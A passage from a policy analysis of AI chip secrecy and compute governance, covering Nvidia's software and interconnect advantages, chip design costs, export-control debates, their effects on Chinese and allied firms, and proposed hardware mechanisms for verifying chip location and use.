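Secrecy meant to hold back a foreign rival can also protect established companies from newcomers at home. A student can learn a lot from a 130-nanometre chip, but a company that wants to compete with Nvidia needs current technology, which Nvidia, Google and Amazon keep secret from one another as well as from China.

### Nvidia's software and network links

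Developers usually write a model in an open-source framework such as PyTorch. The framework runs each operation through a kernel, a small program tuned for one kind of chip. Nvidia has spent two decades building its CUDA software, and it distributes many of its kernels only in compiled form, so other companies can run them but can't read their source code. A rival chip needs its own fast version of every kernel a model uses, because one slow kernel can delay the rest. Nvidia's licence also forbids users from decompiling the output of its tools to run it on another company's chips.

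Nvidia also controls the links between its chips. In 2020 it bought Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, for about $7 billion, and its NVLink technology connects the 72 GPUs in a rack. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and others started an open alternative, UALink, in 2024. Nvidia then began letting other companies' chips use NVLink on terms it sets, and in December 2025 Amazon said that Trainium4, a future version of its accelerator, would support it. Amazon designs Trainium partly to depend less on Nvidia, so its plan to support NVLink suggests that the links are hard to match.

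The software for AI chips may be getting easier to match. OpenAI's engineers had two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, running on the company's first chip within about two months of getting a sample, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. But those models were already trained, and training takes more kinds of kernel and much more traffic between chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend suggests that training is harder to move to a new chip.

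### Whose chips each developer uses

Most frontier developers train on hardware that another company designed, and some of them get it from a direct competitor.

| Developer | Accelerators it uses | What it supplies to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own TPUs | Rents out TPUs, and OpenAI plans to buy some |
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia's, plus rented TPUs | Nothing; it is keeping its own chip for itself |
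| Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs | Nothing |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia's | Rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Rented chips, preferably overseas | Nothing |

Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPU chips. A year later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that OpenAI, another main rival, planned to buy TPUs too. It also said that Oracle's cloud would offer them. If Google runs short of TPUs, it has to decide whether to give priority to its own Gemini models or to its competitors' models.

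OpenAI is trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's chips. It had relied on them almost exclusively, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), and it wants its own chips to power 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029. OpenAI says its first chip, Jalapeño, took nine months from design to finished layout, and that its own models helped with parts of the work. Jalapeño is for running finished models, though, so OpenAI will still need other companies' accelerators for training.

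OpenAI got the hardware knowledge it needed by hiring and contracting. Richard Ho, who leads its chip team, had worked on Google's TPUs. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica provided boards and racks. Neither Google nor Nvidia had to reveal a design. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says that companies that want to lead in AI need their own chips, but he makes money by helping them design those chips.

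Secrecy about models is another reason to design chips in-house. Ho told Tom's Hardware that a developer can't easily work with an outside chip seller to design a chip and a model together, because the models contain valuable research. Nvidia could build a better chip for OpenAI's next model if it knew which operations the model would use, but it also sells to OpenAI's competitors. Google avoids this problem because it makes both chips and models. Trade secrecy therefore favours companies large enough to do both.

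### Design cost and cluster cost

An accelerator costs far less to design than a frontier cluster costs to build. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a large 3-nanometre chip costs about $590 million. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that Nvidia had spent roughly $10 billion developing its Blackwell generation, which includes several chips, networking and software. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the Colossus 2 cluster was $35.8 billion in August 2026. Designing the 3-nanometre chip would add less than 2% to that cost, and a programme the size of Blackwell would add about 28%.

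Design costs still favour large buyers, because a company pays about the same for a design whether it makes ten thousand chips or a million. Suppose that designing an accelerator and its software costs $1 billion, and that each chip then costs $10,000 less than one from Nvidia:

| Accelerators needed | Design cost per accelerator | Net result of designing its own |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | Loses $900 million |
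| 100,000 | $10,000 | Breaks even |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | Saves $9 billion |

Only a company that already plans an enormous cluster gains from designing its own chip. It also needs factories to make the chips. One executive says in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips* that designing a chip and having enough computing capacity are very different problems.

The need for capital therefore limits entry to frontier training more than the secrecy of hardware knowledge does, at least for companies that may legally buy chips. Secrecy does raise the amount of capital they need. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in fiscal 2025, and it could hardly charge so much if others could copy its chips and software. But if accelerators make up half the cost of a site like Colossus 2, and open designs halved their price, the site would still cost about $27 billion, which hardly any start-up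 could raise.

A start-up with good hardware knowledge may also end up strengthening the market leader. Jonathan Ross helped create Google's first TPU, then left to found Groq, which designed fast chips for running models. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion.

### The chip industry's case against wide controls

Export controls also change competition between countries, and American chipmakers say that broad controls weaken the industry they are meant to protect. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of American chip revenue, argued this in comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government later dropped. The association had a financial interest in opposing the rule, which would have reduced its members' sales.

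Some of the association's objections are convincing anyway. The rule gave each country in its middle tier the same quota, 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. In the association's example, India would have got no more than Luxembourg. A single cloud company could have used up a country's quota and shut out its competitors. More than 20 NATO allies were in that tier, including Poland. A chip's computing power could also have counted against quotas several times as it moved between countries for manufacturing and packaging.

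These are faults of one rule, and a better rule could avoid them. The association also warns more broadly that foreign customers will "design out" American parts if they see the United States as an unreliable supplier. It cites reports of Alibaba and Huawei expanding their cloud businesses abroad as evidence that others are ready to replace American suppliers. The danger is not immediate for accelerators, because Huawei can't make enough even for China. It is more serious for ordinary chips and older chipmaking tools, which customers can already buy elsewhere.

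Sudden policy changes also give customers a reason to look for other suppliers. An essay in Lawfare describes how the US government used export controls in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's leading models, then withdrew the controls within three weeks. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic in effect had to shut the models off everywhere. The order concerned models rather than chips, but a foreign company choosing an accelerator for the next five years would have noticed it.

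### Whether sales pay for research

The industry's main economic argument is that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes the licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 as China paying for a chip that Nvidia has already surpassed and so helping to fund the next one.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if they stopped trading with China altogether. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together gain $62 billion, and companies in mainland China $9 billion. The actual controls are far less restrictive than the complete break modelled here.

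Nvidia did not need Chinese revenue to fund its research. In fiscal 2025 it had about $17 billion in revenue from China, and made a profit of about $73 billion after spending about $13 billion on research and development. Losing all its Chinese sales would have hurt shareholders well before it forced the company to lay off engineers. Makers of chipmaking equipment depend more on China, which provided 37% of Applied Materials' revenue and 42% of Lam Research's in fiscal 2024.

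There is little sign so far that U.S. export controls on chips have damaged research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 leading chip companies over the two years before and after the October 2022 controls. Research spending rose 68% at the companies the controls affected and 27% at the others. The controls can't have caused that difference. They covered AI chips and the tools for making them, which customers suddenly wanted most, so the boom in demand may have hidden some harm the controls did to research.

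The losses are easier to see across all industries. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on export-control lists by the US government. The suppliers' shares fell 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, though their investment in buildings and equipment didn't clearly change. They also dropped Chinese customers who weren't on any list, probably for fear that those customers would pass goods on to listed companies, and found no replacements at home or in friendly countries within three years.

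Controls can reduce trade with countries they don't target. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the 2014 restrictions on Russia also reduced the affected companies' exports of other products and their exports to other countries, and lowered their average payroll.

These studies mainly concern sales of goods, so they probably overstate the cost of guarding know-how. Nvidia would lose a lot of revenue if it couldn't sell chips abroad, but it doesn't want to sell its chip layouts anyway. The companies that lose most from a ban on selling know-how are those that need cash, as AMD did when it licensed its processor technology to its Chinese joint ventures.

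Supporters of controls add that a company's position relative to its rivals matters more than lost sales. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* makes this argument while accepting that controls reduce American profits. If foreign suppliers sell China what American companies can't, China may reach the frontier sooner, develop substitutes and then export them. On this view, the worst policy is one under which American companies lose sales and China still gets the technology.

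### What controls did to Chinese companies

Controls seem to make Chinese companies smaller and more inventive. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared companies on the Entity List with similar ones that weren't, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Being listed reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on measures that predict bankruptcy, so most listed companies shrank but survived. The data can't show how many set up new companies to get around the listing.

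The best evidence on how export controls affect invention comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the goods officials dropped from the list. The first group's total imports of the restricted goods, from all countries, fell by more than half. Its research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41%. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications for related technology more than quadrupled.

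A patent application isn't a working product, and these increases started from a low base. Companies in 2007 could still hire and collaborate abroad fairly freely, while an AI chip company today also loses access to foundries and tools. But the finding supports Ball's warning that controls encourage a rival to build its own industry. The response among suppliers is the most worrying part, because it suggests that a ban on one product can create customers for a whole chain of local companies.

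Huawei's results are consistent with the findings of both studies. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after it lost access to TSMC, but it spent slightly more on research than in 2020.

### Allies that compete with one another

One country's export controls can also enrich its allies. Using monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in *Throwing sand in the chips* that American controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. The controls also raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan, but Taiwan's exports fell.

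The study found no significant fall in American equipment exports, so it would be too simple to say that Europe and Japan took these sales from American toolmakers. Chinese foundries may instead have been stocking up before other governments introduced their own controls. Either way, the foundries acquired machines that embody a lot of process knowledge while the United States was trying to withhold it.

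Governments that want to prevent this have to coordinate. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven founding signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands joined in June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU signed the same week. The US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, said in June that no single country controls every part of the AI supply chain (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

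The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, and joining it didn't settle the main dispute. On the same trip to Washington to announce that his country was joining, the Dutch trade minister lobbied against the Match Act. The bill would restrict ASML's sales and servicing of immersion lithography machines in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The Dutch government thinks such a law would infringe its autonomy, and ASML would bear much of the cost.

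Liu and Lin point out in *Here's the thing about chip espionage* that Pax Silica's members guard their secrets from China while competing fiercely with one another. TSMC's secrets ended up at Japan's Tokyo Electron, for instance. In 2025 TSMC also sued a former senior vice-president, Wei-Jen Lo, alleging that he had probably taken secrets to Intel. Mondaq's *Taiwan Just Invoked National Security Law To Protect TSMC Trade Secrets* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors searched his homes and investigated him under the National Security Act, and that Intel denied wrongdoing. In 2023 a South Korean court stopped a former Samsung memory researcher from joining America's Micron. A former employee told CNBC, in a report republished by ot.gr, that a decade ago Samsung worried more about losing engineers to Micron and SK Hynix than to Chinese companies.

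Allied governments can agree on some export controls without revealing much confidential information. A control list can define a lithography machine by how accurately it lines up one layer with the next, a figure that ASML publishes. But to decide which spare part or service visit matters most to a Chinese factory, officials need details of how the machines work and who bought them. ASML has good reason to fear that such details could reach its competitors through an allied government.

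### A few powerful companies at home

Critics of compute governance worry that a policy that holds back rivals abroad will also strengthen a few companies at home. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a similar objection to the Diffusion Rule, which allowed large cloud companies to get a general authorisation to build data centres in many countries. The association said this would create a "global oligopoly". Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and any rule that requires expensive security or paperwork is easier for them to follow than for a newcomer.

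One reply is that a government can oversee a few developers more easily than hundreds. Ball argues that because so few companies build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a huge expansion of the state. Officials can learn who the important engineers are, visit every large site and notice when a company changes its safety practices. If a thousand companies could train frontier models, the overall risk might depend on the least careful one.

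But a small number of companies can also be hard to control. Ball himself warns that regulators in complex technical fields tend to defer to the companies they regulate, because the companies know more. If there are only four or five developers, officials have few others to ask. A government that relies on one of them for its own work may hesitate to punish it. Being able to see what the companies are doing helps only if officials have the staff and legal power to act on it, and Ball notes that BIS lacks the money to enforce even its existing chip controls properly.

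The history of the transistor shows how hard it is to share a technology with domestic companies without foreign companies getting it too. In 1952 AT&T, which was facing an antitrust suit, taught about 40 companies to make transistors and charged them $25,000 each. Texas Instruments was one of them, and much of the American chip industry grew from that knowledge. But some of the 40 were foreign, and Japanese companies soon licensed the technology too.

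Publishing accelerator designs today would probably do less for competition, because newcomers would still lack the tens of billions of dollars needed to build a cluster. Governments could instead stop companies that control scarce chips from using them against rival developers. For example, a competition authority could require Google to offer TPUs to OpenAI and Anthropic on fair terms without making it publish its chip designs. To enforce this, officials would need to see how Google divides its chips between customers and its own Gemini models.

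## Inspecting chips whose designs are secret

A competition authority that wants to know how Google uses its TPUs can demand the records and fine the company if they are false. Rival governments have no such power over each other, so some compute governance proposals would get the evidence from the chips themselves. But a government can't rely on evidence from a foreign chip unless it can check how the chip produces it, and chip designers keep that confidential.

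### Location, use and permission to run

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to an AI chip that helps check or enforce rules about the chip's use. The main proposed mechanisms would report where a chip is, prove what its owner has used it for, or stop it from running without a licence.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which limits how far away the chip can be:

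*greatest possible distance* = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Engineers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

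Proving what a chip has done is harder. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. It puts the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor, and everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through that processor. The processor could count the operations in a training run, or confirm that a developer didn't use certain data, without revealing the data. It could also block a run that broke an agreed rule. Changing the rules would require signatures from a set number of authorised parties, such as several governments.

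The third kind of mechanism makes a chip depend on regular permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which works as follows:

- It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on.
- It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to a licensing authority.
- The authority signs the number with a private key and sends it back.
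- The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which the chip's work then uses up.
- If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as routing data, and the chip no longer works properly.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion.

Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms, including some that work outside the chip, and rated how ready each one is.

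| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring, for rough detection | Deployable now |
| Location checks by reply time, in software | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Embedded off-switches | Needs research and development |

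These are one person's ratings, drawn from published work, so companies may be further ahead in private. But the people proposing these mechanisms are also cautious. Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2024 that some version of FlexHEG was feasible, but unsure how secure it would be or how much it would slow the chip. They were also building a demonstration version for under $5,000 that wouldn't meet all their security requirements. Petrie warns that designing hardware takes years and replacing what is already in use takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for developing on-chip mechanisms, plus 4 years for them to become widespread. On that estimate, mechanisms whose development began today would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

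### Two states agree to a limit

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could reach that limit in about 26 days, based on Epoch AI's August estimate of its size. Huawei's site at Horinger would need about a year. Counting chips therefore lets each government estimate how quickly the other could break the agreement, but not whether it has, because Colossus 2 might have spent those 26 days running existing models for users.

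| What each state must learn about the other | What the United States would want to hide | What China would want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| How many accelerators it has, and where | Military and intelligence clusters | Its own such clusters, SMIC's yield and any smuggled chips |
| How fast each type is | Nvidia's plans for its next chips | Huawei's plans for its next chips |
| How many operations each large training run used | Model weights, data and training methods | Model weights, data and training methods |
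| Whether the chips' counters are honest | Nvidia's and Google's layouts | Huawei's layouts and what SMIC's process can do |

An inspector can easily learn some things about a chip without uncovering its secrets. For example, she can find out how fast a type of chip is by picking one at random and timing a standard calculation on it, without seeing the layout.

Counting all the chips in a country is harder, because it can require process know-how such as a foundry's yield. Suppose a foundry processes 100,000 wafers in a year with 60 dies on each, and inspectors know only that the yield is between 40% and 50%. The foundry could have made between 2.4 million and 3 million working dies. At two dies per accelerator, the inspectors can't account for up to 300,000 accelerators, several times as many as Horinger has. They could instead count finished accelerators at the packaging plants, but they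 would have to watch every plant.

The counters are the hardest part to verify, because a test can show that a counter was accurate during the test but not that it will be accurate next month. To be sure that it will, American inspectors would need the design of Huawei's counter and of whatever connects to it. They would also need to take apart some randomly chosen chips to confirm that SMIC had made them to that design. These inspections would reveal a lot about Huawei's best chip to the government of its main foreign competitor.

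### The H20 and the alleged back doors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower accelerator designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

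Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against ever adding such features, calling a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" that hackers and hostile states would exploit. Less than two weeks after the summons, Beijing was urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

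The accusation is weak evidence that a back door exists. Ansari notes that the H100 already has security features that could support location checks, but that doesn't show that anyone has secretly installed a tracking system. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so it had a reason to discredit the H20 whatever was inside it. Nvidia's denial couldn't settle the matter either, because outsiders have to take the company's word for what its chips contain, and a government that distrusts the United States has little reason to do so.

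The American lawmakers whom the regulator mentioned wanted chips to be tracked openly. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. A July draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed on-site audits and certifications by American companies. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

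The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on his account. His account is still plausible, because reply-time checks on recent chips need only software.

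The Act is close to passing. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If the final text keeps that choice, exporters might comply without changing their chips.

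On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where GPUs are. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, published by TechRadar, says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about a fifth of the number Musk says are running at Colossus 2 alone. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software is open source, that customers can audit it and that it can't disable a GPU. The software is more likely to satisfy the US government than the Chinese government, because customers can see what it collects and sends to Nvidia but still can't see inside the chip it runs on.

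### Four ways to check a secret chip

Governments could get trustworthy evidence without publishing whole chip designs in at least four ways.

| Approach | What it reveals | Whom it requires one to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open design for the security part only | How the security part works, to everyone | The factory that makes the part, or inspectors who check samples |
| Joint development of the security part | The security part and some engineering methods, to the other state | One's own engineers, and the factory |
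| Inspection under confidentiality | The whole design, to a few inspectors | The inspectors, both to judge correctly and to keep quiet |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | A site's location, power use and perhaps network traffic | Whoever builds the devices, and the other state to declare all its sites |

A chip designer loses little by disclosing only the design of the security part, because that part contains almost nothing a rival needs. One of Petrie's security blocks has about one two-millionth as many transistors as an H100, and it does not make the chip faster. Engineers could also start from open designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

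This works better for FlexHEG than for embedded off-switches. FlexHEG's open processor controls everything that passes in or out, so inspectors can learn a lot without knowing how the accelerator does its arithmetic. The off-switches are spread through the accelerator itself. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's physical layout to check that every path for data and calculation depends on several switches. That audit would expose what Nvidia most wants to protect.

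Joint development would give both governments more confidence, since each side's engineers would have helped to choose every circuit. But the engineers would work closely together for years, which is how tacit knowledge spreads. They would learn less from each other about accelerators if they worked together only on the security processor.

Confidential inspection has a legal problem as well as a practical one. American export law exempts published designs, but under the June 2026 rules officials would probably have refused a licence to show an unpublished accelerator design to inspectors in China. It is therefore legally easier to publish the design of a security circuit than to show it confidentially to a few Chinese inspectors, and the US government would have to make an exception for them.

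A small group of reviewers may also fail to convince anyone else. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for telephones that gave the authorities a way to listen in. The government kept the encryption algorithm secret but let five outside cryptographers study it. They found no serious weakness, but critics remained unconvinced, and the chip soon failed because of public opposition and lack of demand.

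Devices outside the chip avoid these problems, and some are ready now. Each state could build power meters for the other's data centres and let the other side examine them first. But inspectors would also need to know which chips were inside to estimate computing power from electricity use, since Colossus 2 gets about 2.4 times as much computing power from a megawatt as Horinger does. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

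If the two governments wanted an agreement next year, they would have to rely on meters, chip counts and site visits, which could support a limit on the size of clusters. Limiting the operations in each training run requires something like FlexHEG, and so would take several more years.

### Whether to publish the security part

Publishing a security design lets attackers study it at leisure before they get hold of a chip. This matters more for hardware than for software, because a manufacturer can't fix a flaw in the circuits of chips it has already shipped. An agreement about frontier AI would also attract attackers with government laboratories.

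Cryptographers' standard argument against relying on secret designs dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. AES, the main encryption standard today, came out of an open competition in which researchers spent years trying to break one another's published designs. The American government uses it for classified information. Petrie's main off-switch design follows the same principle. The chip holds only a public key, which can be used to check licences but not to create them, and the licensing authority keeps the private key elsewhere.

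Secrecy has also often failed to hide flaws. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper Chip's system for government access, although the encryption algorithm was still classified. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, the protected area Intel built into its processors.

But Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers. A tamper-proof enclosure depends on materials and sensors as well as mathematics, so knowing how it was built probably helps an attacker. Ansari argues that an enclosure doesn't have to withstand every attack by a state if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. International inspectors safeguard nuclear material in roughly this way.

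In an agreement between two states, keeping the design secret would achieve very little, because the most capable attacker is the other state, which has to examine the security component before it can trust the component. Secrecy would keep the design from weaker attackers, but also from the independent researchers most likely to find a flaw in time to fix it.
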